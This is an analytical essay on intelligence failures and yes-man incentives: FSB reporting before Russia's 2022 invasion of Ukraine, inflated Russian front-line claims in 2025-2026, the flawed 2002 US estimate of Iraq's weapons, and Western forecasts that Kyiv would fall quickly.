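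On 21 February Putin called the Security Council together in the Kremlin, and state television broadcast the meeting. He asked the members one by one whether Russia should recognise the two separatist republics in the Donbas as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the SVR, stumbled and talked about giving Western governments one last chance. When Putin told him to speak plainly, he said he supported bringing the republics into Russia, and Putin told him that this wasn't the question. Borogan pointed out that nobody had cut the footage, and she thinks Putin wanted people to see him surrounded by pathetic men.

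Starr FM, citing RUSI's study, reports that the SVR had asked Putin to delay the invasion. If that is true, Naryshkin may have hesitated for good reason. Or he may only have been afraid of giving the wrong answer. The meeting could hardly have exposed the flaws in the invasion plan, because the question was about recognising two republics, the cameras were running, and the attack was three days away.

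### The reported arrest of Beseda

On 11 March 2022 Soldatov reported that Beseda and his deputy were under arrest on suspicion of embezzling money meant for operations in Ukraine and knowingly supplying bad information about its politics. If true, this would suggest that Putin thought the Fifth Service had deceived him.

Other accounts contradict the report that Beseda was arrested. Four sources told IStories that he had not been, and an acquaintance called him untouchable. In August a senior American official told Miller and Belton there was "pretty good reason to believe" that he was still in his job. Soldatov answered in an interview with RFE/RL that Putin had released Beseda because the story had become too big, and that the Kremlin wanted to show everything was going to plan. According to Soldatov, Beseda kept his rank while his deputies did his work. The Russian authorities had opened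 a criminal case against Soldatov, which he attributed to his reporting on the FSB's troubles.

In March 2025 Beseda, by then an adviser to the director of the FSB, was one of the two men who led the Russian side in talks with the Americans in Riyadh. He was certainly not in lasting disgrace, though he could still have been detained briefly three years earlier. Even if an arrest were confirmed, we could infer little from it about his reports, since Putin might have punished him for the missing money or for the failure of the operation in Kyiv.

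### Flattery, honest belief or orders

Many of the officials and officers quoted in these accounts think the FSB told Putin what he wanted to hear. Soldatov told RFE/RL that since 2016 the Kremlin had been punishing selected officers, including generals, for economic crimes and not for failing at their jobs. An officer who fears this has more reason to worry about falling out of favour than about being wrong. An IStories source said that officers who report unwelcome things don't get promoted. A former FSB officer said that when two services disagree, their superior calls them in and tells them to sort it out, and both know that the answer has to match his view. This is the yes-man incentive in Prendergast's model, and it removes the main benefit of having a second service.

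The intercepts better fit the explanation that FSB officers believed what they reported. An officer who knew that Kyiv would resist would have had little reason to pick out a flat by the river. Kovalenko was a handler, however, and may have known less than the people who wrote the briefings. The FSB also had some grounds for confidence. In 2014 Russian helicopters and transport planes flew troops into Crimea, and the Ukrainian General Staff refused to order them shot down. According to RUSI, the planners of 2022 largely hoped to repeat that success. Some agents apparently did help the 2022 invasion. Ukraine has charged the former head of the SBU in Kherson, the first major city to fall, with telling his men to abandon their posts.

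But Russia had recruited most of its agents to support a very different policy. A politician paid to oppose ties with the West had not necessarily agreed to help an invading army, and some agents kept the money and did nothing. FSB officers still told their superiors that the network would actively support an invasion. RUSI, quoted in the Washington Post, says the Russian services "lack self-awareness, or at least the honesty" to report accurately on their own work, which leaves open whether the officers were lying or believed their own reports.

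RUSI's *No War for Old Spies*, by Philip Davies and Toby Steward, focuses on the leaders' backgrounds. Putin, Patrushev, Naryshkin and the FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, all joined the KGB in the 1970s. They learned to see a secret service as a tool for protecting the regime and acting against its enemies, with the analysis of foreign countries a lesser task. If they shared the same outdated ideas, they could have misjudged Ukraine without any flattery. However, the paper's main conclusion is that Russia failed to hide its plans from modern surveillance, which better explains why it lost the element of surprise than why it misjudged Ukrainian opinion.

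Soldatov argues, more radically, that Putin, as a former intelligence officer, considers himself the expert and expected "actions, not data" from the FSB. In Soldatov's account, tanks would drive in, Zelensky would flee, crowds would demand change, and the Fifth Service's people would then take over.

The dates give this some support. The FSB was apparently planning an occupation by July 2021, and the Americans confronted Patrushev with the invasion plan about three months before the war. So the polls of January and February 2022 came too late to have caused the decision to prepare for an invasion, although Putin could still have called it off. The April 2021 poll was early enough to have influenced that decision, but its result was discouraging. Soldatov's explanation doesn't clear the Fifth Service entirely, though, because if the plan relied on crowds taking to the streets, someone had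 to judge that they would.

### Applying the four tests

Somebody connected with the FSB knew that only 2% of Ukrainians would see a Russian advance as liberation. It is less certain that Beseda or his deputies understood what this meant, and the officers choosing flats in Kyiv seem not to have understood it. The evidence therefore meets the first test only for people whose names and ranks are unknown.

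Someone probably slanted the FSB's reports, since Western officials and Russian officers both say so and had no obvious reason to coordinate their stories. This won't be proven until somebody can compare a briefing to Putin with the polls it was based on.

The evidence that Putin believed in a quick victory is stronger, because he risked his army on it. The columns brought riot police to disperse crowds, but too little fuel and ammunition for a long war. Watling says in *Why didn't Ukraine fall* that the presidential administration expected Kyiv to fall within 72 hours. But Putin may not have got this belief from the FSB. His speech before the invasion dwelt on the failures of Ukrainian government in language close to that of the surveys, but he had been saying similar things for years.

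The case for blaming the FSB is weakest on the fourth test. Putin could have learned of Ukrainians' hostility from a survey published in December 2021, which found that three in four considered Russia a hostile state. He also reportedly turned down his foreign intelligence chief's request for more time. If Putin had already decided that Ukraine belonged with Russia, he might have dismissed an honest briefing too.

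An accurate report from the Fifth Service might still have changed how Putin attacked. If he had expected Kyiv to fight, he could have concentrated his forces in the south and east, where the surveys were least discouraging, or waited until they had the supplies for a long campaign. Either choice could have made the invasion more dangerous for Ukraine.

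## Russia since the invasion: false reports of captured territory

On 30 March 2022, five weeks into the invasion, White House communications director Kate Bedingfield told reporters that Putin's senior advisers were deceiving him because they were "too afraid to tell him the truth" about how badly his army was doing and how much sanctions were hurting the economy. Reuters' *Putin misled by ‘yes men’ in military* reported that European officials agreed.

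Bedingfield was drawing on newly declassified intelligence, Madhani and Merchant (2022) reported in *Putin's 'yes men' advisers are lying to him about the invasion*. But she gave no evidence, because she did not want to compromise sources and methods, according to KRIS TV. The most specific example came from an unnamed American official quoted in The National Interest's *Are Putin's Advisers Lying to Him About the War in Ukraine?*, who claimed Putin hadn't known that his army was using conscripts in Ukraine and losing them. Putin had said publicly that no conscripts were fighting, and his defence ministry then admitted that some were. This fits the official's claim, but Putin might have known and been lying.

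Bedingfield also said that Putin "felt misled by the Russian military". If so, he had already caught his generals in a false report and had reason to distrust the next one. The Americans had a motive to publicise the quarrel, since publicity might make Putin and his generals trust each other even less. Outsiders can't check what his advisers told him in March 2022, but they can check many of the army's later claims to have captured towns against film from the same places.

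### How to capture a village on paper

Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, thinks the false claims begin with Putin's demands. He says in Kirichenko's *Does Putin Have Any Clue About the Real Ukrainian Frontline?* (2026) that commanders at all levels get objectives and deadlines they can't meet, so they lie to keep their posts.

Since 2025, Russian infantry have attacked in tiny groups that try to slip past the Ukrainian lines on foot while drones hunt them, according to Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026). Suppose a regiment has orders to take a village by Friday, and three of its men reach the first houses and hold up a flag for a drone camera. The regiment sends the film to its division and reports the village captured. The three men may be dead within the hour, but the division has a deadline too, so it passes the claim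 on and perhaps claims the next wood as well. One Russian military blogger, cited in Channel 24's *Российские военкоры возмущены ложью командования о ситуации на фронте*, said that each level of command exaggerates false reports further. He said that commanders do this to get promoted and that their superiors encourage it.

The original report may be partly true, because small groups from both armies are scattered over several kilometres and Russian soldiers can be in a village that their army doesn't control. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front largely from footage whose location it can identify, counts such cases as infiltration, not capture.

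On 20 November 2025, Russian commanders told Putin that they had taken Kupyansk and three smaller places. The next day, according to Radio Svoboda's *ISW* (2025), footage appeared of groups of two to five soldiers raising flags in all four. ISW judged that the soldiers had infiltrated without changing who controlled the ground. Because the footage appeared after the briefing, some of these soldiers may have been sent in to support a claim their superiors had already made. Lee says the Ukrainians have inflicted heavy losses on units that send men forward to raise flags.

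Some claims rely on fake or apparently old video rather than soldiers on the ground. According to Realitatea (2026), ISW found at least 35 videos from June to August 2026 that had been made or altered with AI to support claims of captured towns, and linked them to at least ten Russian units. In late November, Russian sources posted footage of villages near Kharkiv with green leaves on the trees. ISW concluded that it was probably from July or August, before Ukraine retook the villages, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Ані російські, ані українські сили не просунулися на фронті 28 листопада* (2026) reports.

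One exchange at the meeting of 20 November 2025 doesn't fit Lee's explanation very well. Lieutenant General Sergei Medvedev, who commanded the Southern Group of Forces, said the army planned to take most of the town of Kostiantynivka by the middle of December. Putin replied that specific dates did not matter. He may have said so for the audience, since the Kremlin publicised the meeting. Even if he meant it, Medvedev's colonels still served under a general who had named a date. A year later the Ukrainians still held positions in the town.

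### Beautiful reports

Russian military bloggers call such claims "beautiful reports". Most of these bloggers support the war, so they have little reason to make Ukraine look successful, though many have their own quarrels with the defence ministry. In January 2026, a blogger who raises money for the troops used the phrase to describe a briefing by Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff. Another wrote that the ministry's reports from the Kupyansk area described a "parallel reality", according to Dagens (2026).

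False reports also endanger Russian soldiers. Lee says Russian commanders have maps that show their troops 10 to 15 kilometres further forward than they are. A supply officer using such a map might send trucks down a road the Ukrainians can still fire on. Bloggers complained in September 2026 that an officer can hardly ask for an attack on a place his superiors have already reported as taken, according to Independent en Español's *Putin tiene una visión “distorsionada” de la guerra en Ucrania*. He would also struggle to ask for artillery fire on it, because the map would show the shells landing on his own side. He can admit the report was false or attack with whatever he has. Kirichenko writes that commanders often throw in more troops to take ground they have already claimed.

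One more forgiving blogger said in October 2025 that Gerasimov was again reporting events before they happened, but that his reports would soon come true, according to NV's *Маскарад в камуфляже* (2025). The prediction had some basis at the time. Russia gained about 4,850 square kilometres in 2025 by ISW's count, and when an army is advancing, a commander who claims a village early may well take it before anyone checks. In 2026 Ukrainian drones disrupted the supply routes behind the Russian front and the advance almost stopped, so many of the early claims stayed false.

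### Kupyansk and Sviatohirsk

Gerasimov had been making claims about Kupyansk, a town in north-eastern Ukraine, since August 2025. On 26 October he told Putin that his troops had surrounded it and trapped 18 Ukrainian battalions in the area. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 26, 2025* (2025) found no evidence for his claims, and several Russian bloggers said he had lied. By 16 November the Ukrainians were reporting that they controlled the town and had cut off the Russians in its north. This broadly matched what analysts could see, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 16, 2025* (2025). Four days later Gerasimov told Putin that Russia had captured all of Kupyansk.

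New York Post's *Nearly four years into war, Russia has gained little* (2026) reports that Ukrainian counter-attacks had retaken much of Kupyansk by January. In May Gerasimov was still describing advances west of the town that went beyond the boldest claims of Russian nationalists, according to ISW (2026). In November 2026, a year after the announced capture, Russian soldiers were getting into several parts of the town but could not dig in. Channel 24's *Росія зменшує активність на Сході і активізує наступ на Півдні* attributes their failure to dig in to Ukrainian drones, citing a source that covers the Russian forces there.

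Putin's claim to have captured Sviatohirsk, a small monastery town in the north of the Donetsk region, was discredited much faster. He announced the capture in early September 2026, and within days Andriy Biletsky, who commanded Ukraine's Third Army Corps, published a video from the town and called it his corps's rear area. The Ukrainians had been keeping quiet about their own operations, and *Putin's Battlefield Boasts Collapse in Humiliating Fashion* (Verbalaitis, 2026) suggests that their silence misled the Kremlin. If so, Russian commanders may have exaggerated less than it seemed and missed a Ukrainian advance.

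Putin's claim about Sviatohirsk looks more like a mistake than a calculated lie. He gained little from a claim that Biletsky, a Ukrainian general, could refute by driving into the town, and it gave Biletsky a propaganda victory. It is harder to believe that Putin was still mistaken about Kupyansk months after its announced capture, because Russians who supported the war were contradicting his generals online, where anyone on his staff could read it.

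### Six thousand square kilometres

On 16 October 2026 Putin and Gerasimov gave totals for the whole front at a command post. UA.News' *The Russians' actual gains on the front lines are 45 times smaller* (2026) sets them against ISW's estimates:

| | Putin or Gerasimov | ISW |
|---|---|---|
| Gained since the start of the year | about 6,500 sq km | about 100 sq km |
| Settlements taken since the start of the year | 310 | 69 |
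| Gained since 1 September | more than 1,800 sq km | net loss of 122 sq km |
| Donetsk region still in Ukrainian hands | 2,748 sq km | 5,530 sq km |
| Zaporizhzhia region still in Ukrainian hands | 16.5% | 24.6% |
| Distance from Russian troops to the city of Zaporizhzhia | 5 km | about 21 km |

According to UNN's *Putin claimed the capture of 6,500 sq km of Ukraine* (2026), ISW put Russia's net gain from January to September at 144.5 square kilometres, about 2% of Putin's total. This is higher than the estimate in the table because it stops before October, when Russia was losing ground.

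Estimates of Russia's gains depend more on whether one subtracts the territory Ukraine took back than on the period covered. Russia gained about 464 square kilometres from January to March, lost 397 in April and May, gained about 158 over the summer and lost 81 in September. Adding only the gains gives about 622. Clément Molin, a French analyst who tracks the front from open sources, put Russia's gains at about 650 by mid-September, though he may have counted differently.

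Even for a single month, the figures vary with the method. OBOZ.UA's *У листопаді армія Путіна зазнала рекордних втрат* (2026) reports ISW's finding that the Russians seized or secured 197 square kilometres in November 2026, or 232 including places they had only infiltrated. Ukraine recovered 214 square kilometres that month. ISW gave Russia's net gain as 20, although subtracting 214 from the two Russian figures gives −17 and 18. Russian soldiers had already been present in about 36% of the 197 square kilometres and dug in there during November.

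Press accounts of ISW's totals don't always agree either. Zerkalo.az's *Российская армия второй месяц подряд теряет территории в Украине* (2026) reports that Russia lost 241 square kilometres between the start of September and the third week of October, which would wipe out its gains for the year. But the Hindustan Times reports a net gain of about 119 square kilometres (46 square miles) up to the end of October. ISW may have revised its map in between. Government maps also differ from other estimates. White House maps from August 2025 showed 73% of the Zaporizhzhia region under Russian control, but Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Oct. 29, 2025* (2025) gave an estimate of only 65%, although Russia had gained ground overall in the meantime.

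None of these differences comes close to explaining Putin's number. To reach 6,500 square kilometres by mid-October, his army would have had to take almost 700 every month without losing any. Molin says that even analysts favourable to Russia credit it with about 3,000 square kilometres less than the Russian authorities claim.

Putin's total doesn't match his own earlier figures either. According to Realitatea, he claimed 3,000 square kilometres for the year in early July and another 270 by early September. Adding the 1,800 that Gerasimov claimed from 1 September gives about 5,100. The earlier counts of captured settlements were 133 up to July, 15 in August and Gerasimov's 92, which add up to 240, not 310. Whoever prepared the October briefing apparently either didn't compare it with the earlier ones or didn't expect Putin to.

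A year earlier, in October 2025, Putin claimed that Russia had captured almost 5,000 square kilometres that year, and ISW could verify 3,561, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin still believes Russia can outlast the West and Ukraine* (2025). His figure therefore went from about 1.4 times ISW's to 45 times in a year. Commanders could have kept reporting the progress their plans required after the progress had stopped, but the government could also have deliberately exaggerated more to hide a failed offensive.

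### The line on the negotiating table

Putin may know that the claims are false and find them useful. On 10 and 11 November 2026 Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi. According to Zelensky, quoted in NV's *Кремль будет строить дальнейшие переговоры о территориях на вымышленной линии фронта* (2026), Russian military and intelligence officers told the other delegations that Russia held half of the Donbas territory that Ukraine actually controlled. Zelensky responded with video evidence that Ukrainian troops were still there. On 12 November Putin met the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner in Moscow and tried to convince them that Russia controlled Kostiantynivka, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Переговори показали, що РФ не збирається йти на компроміси*. He had first made that claim on 3 July.

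Molin argues that Russia will go into the talks with a front line based on its claim to have captured 6,500 square kilometres. A ceasefire on that line would give Russia at least five towns it hasn't fully taken, including Kupyansk and Kostiantynivka. If Ukrainian troops stayed in those towns, Moscow could accuse them of breaking the ceasefire. The Atlantic Council also sees Western leaders as Putin's main audience, since they may stop helping Ukraine if they think it is bound to lose.

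The American government has its own intelligence about the front. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said publicly that the Ukrainians had stopped almost every Russian advance over the past year, according to Dnes.bg's *От бункерите си Путин разказва за славни военни победи*. Putin could still hope that President Trump and his envoys would believe him over the CIA. Niland (2026), in *You Can’t Solve Russia’s War With Fantasy Facts*, thinks false claims about the front line are misleading some people in the West.

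ISW has not settled on one explanation. In May it wrote that Russia's top command might be "either unaware of or unwilling to admit" the facts, in September that Putin's view was seriously distorted, and in October that the Kremlin was exaggerating deliberately. Lee thinks Putin probably believes the front is in a better state than it is. In August 2025 Putin gave an assurance that one reported advance was "absolutely true", and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The fog of war* (2025) took this as a hint that he knew other reports were false. The phrase is weak evidence for that, since it is a figure of speech.

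Putin does hear bad news on other subjects. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gerasimov was giving him an overly optimistic account of the fighting, while other trusted people told him the war was straining the economy, according to MTV Uutiset's *ISW*. The head of the central bank and the finance minister had warned the Kremlin that resources were shrinking. So the American statement of 2022 was too sweeping, at least for later years, when some senior officials did dare to speak. Officials seem to be safer giving bad news in private. Andrei Klepach, an economist at the state development bank, lost his post in 2026 after the public learned of a speech in which he dismissed hopes of a Ukrainian collapse.

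### Deceived or deceiving

The army's orders show that some commanders know the truth. Gerasimov reported the capture of Dobropillia on 16 October, but in November the Russians were still sending large numbers of infantry to try to take it. Whoever sent them knew that the town had not fallen. Officers who order a flag-raising to back up a claim of capture also know that the claim is false, so the case meets the first two of the four tests better than the FSB's pre-war reports do. But ISW thinks the senior command also has a distorted picture, so some of the generals may be passing on falsehoods that they believe.

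The maps Putin uses in private would make it easier to judge whether he believes the reports. If his own map showed the true front line and his negotiators carried a different one, he would be deceiving the Americans. His private orders would be almost as useful as evidence. If he believed his forces held Kupyansk, he would want to move troops through it or send its garrison elsewhere, and his staff would have to invent reasons why this couldn't be done.

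Putin's reaction to being proved wrong is some evidence too. If Bedingfield was right, Putin felt misled by his military in 2022, yet in October 2026 Gerasimov was still in his post and briefing him. Putin, or at least his staff, had also seen Biletsky's video embarrass him a month earlier. Perhaps he doesn't mind false reports that he can use. Or he may think the details are wrong but the general direction is right. Niland writes that in late November Putin wondered aloud why Ukraine refused to hand over the last tenth of the Donetsk region when it would lose that land sooner or later. By ISW's figures, the Ukrainians still held a fifth of the region, and the Russians had been losing ground there.

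If Putin were bluffing and knew his army had stalled, he would have good reason to settle while the bluff still worked, but if he believed the false reports, he would wait for the rest of the Donbas to fall. He has been waiting, which favours the view that he is deceived, at least about the trend of the fighting. But he could also be waiting for Western support to run out, even if he knows his army has stalled.

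An accurate map probably would not have changed Putin's terms. In June 2024, long before the inflated totals of 2026, he was demanding all four partly occupied regions, including land his troops had never held. An honest briefing might have more effect on how he fights. In November 2026, by Ukraine's unverified count, Russia had more than 68,000 men killed or badly wounded, for a net gain of 20 square kilometres. A leader who knew this might call off some attacks even if he kept all his demands.

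## The same mistakes without fear: Western intelligence on Iraq and Ukraine

On the day he invaded Ukraine, Putin told the visiting Pakistani prime minister, Imran Khan, that the war would be over in a few weeks, according to a Guardian investigation that the Taipei Times reprinted in 2026. American and British intelligence also expected a short war, although none of their analysts risked prison for saying otherwise. They had also been wrong in 2002, when they told their governments that Saddam had chemical and biological weapons. If officials with little to fear make errors this large, the errors of Saddam's and Putin's subordinates don't by themselves show that fear was to blame.

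### The Estimate of October 2002

On 9 September 2002 an American senator asked the intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. An Estimate is the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement. It normally takes several months, but this time they had three weeks, and their representatives had only one very long meeting to work on their differences. The Estimate recorded those that remained as dissents.

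The agencies concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make more. They also thought it was producing chemical weapons again, probably had up to 500 tonnes of them, and was developing drones that were probably meant to spread biological agents. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no support for any of this. The WMD Commission (2005), led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, told President Bush in the letter opening its report that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements. Almost the only thing they got right was that some Iraqi missiles could fly further than the United Nations allowed.

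The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq traces the errors to an earlier one. In 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the 1991 war they discovered it had been much closer. Analysts did not want Saddam to fool them again. They had little new information, so they assumed he was still hiding something. The commission considered this assumption initially reasonable, but over the years analysts came to demand proof that he had no weapons.

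For example, Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which spin fast to enrich uranium. But the tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When the Iraqis said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called it a cover story. By then almost nothing the Iraqis did could have changed the analysts' minds. Saddam had reasoned in the same way when he took both a retreat and a defeat as proof of American weakness.

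Nearly all the information about the mobile plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts trusted him because his stories fitted what they already believed. Officers in the agency's clandestine branch spent months pointing out problems with him. Secretary of State Colin Powell never heard about these problems, even though he was removing weak claims from his upcoming speech to the United Nations. Some officials who knew of the doubts didn't know how much depended on Curveball, while others knew this but said they hadn't heard of the doubts. A few people in WINPAC, the CIA's centre for analysing weapons, knew both and didn't tell Powell.

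The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached similar conclusions in July 2004. It found that the agencies had overstated their evidence or lacked it, and it blamed "groupthink" at the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005).

### Orders and hints

Many people suspected a simpler cause, that the White House had demanded evidence for a war it had already chosen. In July 2002 the head of MI6, Richard Dearlove, returned from Washington and told British ministers that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The National Security Archive (2013), an American group that collects declassified documents, includes the minutes of that meeting in its selection of papers on the war and argues that the CIA's leaders eagerly joined the campaign to sell the invasion.

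The WMD Commission found no case in which an analyst changed a judgement because of political pressure. The analysts who had worked on Iraqi weapons all told the commission they had not done so. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau said policymakers had never pressed for the "right" answer. His account is fairly credible, because his bureau had disagreed with the other agencies about the nuclear programme and had said so in the Estimate.

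However, an analyst doesn't need an order to change a finding if he knows what his superiors want. In Prendergast's model, a hint from an aide is enough to make him suppress his research. People remember such an order and investigators can ask them about it, but a hint may leave no trace. An analyst who takes the hint may never form a different judgement, and so have no change to report later.

The commission also considered whether analysts had skewed their work to please policymakers without being asked, and again found no evidence. But it found a climate in which dissent was difficult. WINPAC analysts said their managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. The Energy Department, which employed experts on centrifuges, thought the tubes were more likely for rockets, yet agreed on other grounds that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. One of its analysts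 denied any political pressure, but said the department had not wanted to contradict that view just before a war.

Conformity can't be the whole explanation. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of analysts at WINPAC, the CIA centre behind many of the worst errors, said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The figure for the CIA's analytical branch as a whole was 23%, so WINPAC was not unusually conformist by this measure. The assumption that Saddam was hiding weapons was also older than the Bush administration, and other countries' intelligence services shared it.

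All of this relies heavily on what the analysts said about themselves. "I believed it" is a better excuse for an American analyst than "I wrote what they wanted". Captured Iraqi generals had the opposite incentive, so comparing the two sets of interviews will exaggerate the difference between Washington and Baghdad.

An accurate Estimate might not have prevented the war. In July, more than two months before the agencies finished the Estimate, Dearlove reported that Washington already saw military action as inevitable. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. But Powell was cutting claims he didn't trust, so an accurate Estimate would probably at least have changed his speech.

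### Forecasts that Kyiv would fall

Nineteen years later the same agencies did much better at first. From the autumn of 2021 the CIA and MI6 warned that Russia might invade all of Ukraine, and by January they knew that it planned to land troops at Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv. Several of their allies didn't believe them. But the sceptics had a better idea of how such an invasion would go:

| | Would Russia try to take Kyiv? | Would it succeed quickly? |
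|---|---|---|
| CIA and MI6 | Yes | Yes |
| French military intelligence | Unlikely, until the evening before | No, the cost would be "monstrous" |
| Polish foreign intelligence | Unlikely, until the last two weeks | No, the troops in Belarus looked too weak |
| What happened | Yes | No |

Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, reportedly told the CIA's director that Russia would not invade Ukraine. Kahl was in Kyiv when the invasion began, and Polish intelligence had to help get him out.

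The American forecasts varied, but all were gloomy. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) collects many of them. American officials told journalists that Russia could overwhelm the Ukrainian army relatively quickly but might struggle to hold the country. The secretary of Ukraine's security council recalled hearing that his country would last four or five days. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, later said she had expected the Russians to take Kyiv in a couple of weeks.

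In March 2022 Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted to senators that he had doubted Ukraine's will to fight and called this "a bad assessment". The assessment had mattered before the war, when Ukraine's defence minister visited the Pentagon in November 2021, asked for more and better weapons, and got a firm refusal. He compared himself to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine.

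The Poles and the Americans both went wrong partly because they trusted what Russians reported to each other. The Poles assumed that Russia's intelligence services would tell Putin he wasn't welcome in Ukraine, and that he therefore wouldn't try to conquer it. The Americans had excellent information about the invasion plan but relied too much on the Russian army's own estimates of its strength. One American intelligence official regretted not having an informant among Russia's generals who could have admitted that he had never reported honestly.

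This makes Ukraine an imperfect example of error without fear. If Russian officers exaggerated their strength to please their superiors, and the CIA read their estimates, that flattery caused some of the American error. Something similar happened with Iraq, where Saddam had deliberately left his enemies, and even his own generals, unsure whether he possessed banned weapons.

### What the outside experts missed

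Academics and think-tank analysts made the same forecast with less access to secrets. In the CSIS study *The Russia-Ukraine War*, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) found that leading experts had grossly overestimated the Russian army and dismissed Ukraine's chances. Cohen and O'Brien were struck most by how certain the experts had been. The forecasts also did harm, because some experts argued against arming Ukraine, saying the war would be over before the weapons could make a difference.

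In the study's prologue, the historian Hew Strachan lists the assumptions behind the forecasts. Analysts counted soldiers and tanks, which are easier to measure than morale. On paper Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, but it had gathered only about 175,000 at the border to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. Analysts treated Ukraine's size as a weakness, though it was a much bigger problem for the invader. They paid little attention to what Ukrainian soldiers had learned from eight years of fighting in the Donbas.

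British, American and Canadian instructors had been training the Ukrainian army for years and knew more about it than others in Western governments. But the British filed their instructors' reports as paperwork about military cooperation and did not pass them to the people judging whether Ukraine could defend itself. The instructors were close to an independent source on the Ukrainian army, and their information could be lost this way without anyone being afraid to report it.

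The experts had a defence. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022), written two months into the war, accepted that most analysts had expected a better Russian performance but warned against sweeping conclusions about Russian power. In a piece published by the think tank CNAS (2022), another analyst pointed out that the invasion plan ignored Russia's own doctrine and even basic principles such as having a single commander. On this view, the experts had correctly judged what the Russian army could do with a sensible plan, but Putin gave it a foolish one. That explains part of the error, but not why so few of them expected the Ukrainians to fight well. Cohen and O'Brien had their own stake in the argument, because they had been calling for the experts to account for themselves since spring 2022.

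Gustafson and colleagues suggest that the collapse of the Afghan army in August 2021 may also have made analysts reluctant to be optimistic about another army that the West had trained. If so, these analysts were correcting for their last mistake, as the weapons analysts had done after 1991.

Ukraine's government is a third example. Zelensky feared that talk of war would wreck the economy, and he insisted that there would be no major invasion. One senior official recalled that many of his colleagues were uneasy but decided "the safest thing was to agree with the president". Zelensky was an elected leader with no reputation for killing his ministers. His generals made a few preparations without his knowledge, and one of them said they might have faced trial if Russia had not invaded.

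### How much an error proves

Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that a government's officials were afraid to speak, and then learns that the government made a gross error. If such an error is 90% likely with fear and 60% likely without it, then 90 out of 100 frightened governments and 60 out of 100 unfrightened ones would be expected to make it. The frightened governments are 90 of those 150, so the error should raise the historian's estimate that the officials were afraid only from 50% to 60%.

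The result depends on how often unfrightened officials are wrong. If they were wrong only 10% of the time, the same error would move him to 90%. Nobody knows the true figure, and nobody can infer it from the Estimate and the forecasts about Kyiv. People study those cases because they were failures, and the agencies that misjudged the battle for Kyiv had just predicted the invasion correctly. But the cases make 10% look too low for hard questions about closed regimes.

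Historians already know that Saddam's officials were afraid, and want to know whether their fear made a difference. If we assume that fear never prevents an error, then in the first set of figures 60 of the 90 errors in frightened governments would have happened anyway, and fear would have been decisive in only a third.

Proof that someone knew better and kept silent is much stronger evidence. Suppose historians could find such proof in 40% of the frightened governments that made the error, but in only 4% of the unfrightened ones. Finding it would then raise the historian's estimate from 60% to 94%. The Curveball affair suggests that 4% may be too low, since officials who risked only their careers also failed to pass on what they knew. If the figure is 20%, the proof raises the estimate only to 75%.

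Historians usually have only someone's word, which is weaker evidence. Suppose 80% of defeated officials in frightened governments say they knew the truth and dared not tell it, and 50% in other governments would say the same to save their reputations. A historian who was 60% sure that a government was frightened would become 71% sure after hearing one of its officials say this. Most of the Iraqi evidence is of this kind, and the Russian evidence is thinner. One anonymous insider told the Guardian's reporters that Naryshkin, the foreign intelligence chief who stumbled at the televised meeting, had information about Ukraine that contradicted everyone else's but was too weak a man to press it. Another source, close to Dmitry Kozak, said that Kozak told Putin at that meeting that an invasion would be a disaster. If both sources are right, Naryshkin kept silent, but Kozak warned Putin, who went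 to war anyway.

### Who finds out sooner

Open governments might make as many errors as dictatorships and still do better, because they discover them earlier and can say so.

The Americans discovered their mistakes on Iraq too late to affect the decision to invade, and even then the CIA resisted correcting them. In the summer and autumn of 2003, analysts who had gone to Iraq found that Curveball had lost his government job in 1995 and had been abroad during an accident he claimed to have witnessed. When one of them reported this, his office director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst said he was later told to leave WINPAC. A colleague who wanted to reassess the chemical weapons had to leave too. Managers worried about how a retraction would look to the agency's leaders and the administration. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, but by March 2005 WINPAC had still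 not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons.

People outside the agency were quicker. The Senate committee published its criticism 16 months after the invasion, and the WMD Commission later named three organisations whose cultures it thought ordinary reform might not change. Saddam never allowed this kind of criticism. But the Americans could settle whether Iraq had the weapons only because their army had occupied the country and could search it.

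Western analysts corrected their error on Ukraine within weeks, since anyone could see that Kyiv had not fallen. Putin found out just as fast and withdrew his forces from around Kyiv. A dictator can learn from a lost battle about as well as a democracy can. But in the West, senators could then question Berrier in public, and the experts' critics could publish a study of their failure. Russia's parliament has not questioned Gerasimov in this way, and he was still giving Putin wildly inflated figures in 2026.

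Public criticism doesn't always change people's minds. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion and What They're Still Missing* faults the media for still quoting many of the analysts who got Russia wrong. In 2024 Cohen and O'Brien thought Western governments were still holding back weapons from Ukraine partly because of the original misjudgement.

People can also learn too much from a mistake. European governments dismissed the American warnings in 2021 partly because they remembered Iraq. "I'm old enough to remember 2003," one foreign minister told the American secretary of state. After the invasion, a German official said the main lesson was to work much more with worst-case scenarios. The WMD Commission had listed worst-case thinking among the reasons the Americans were wrong about Iraq.

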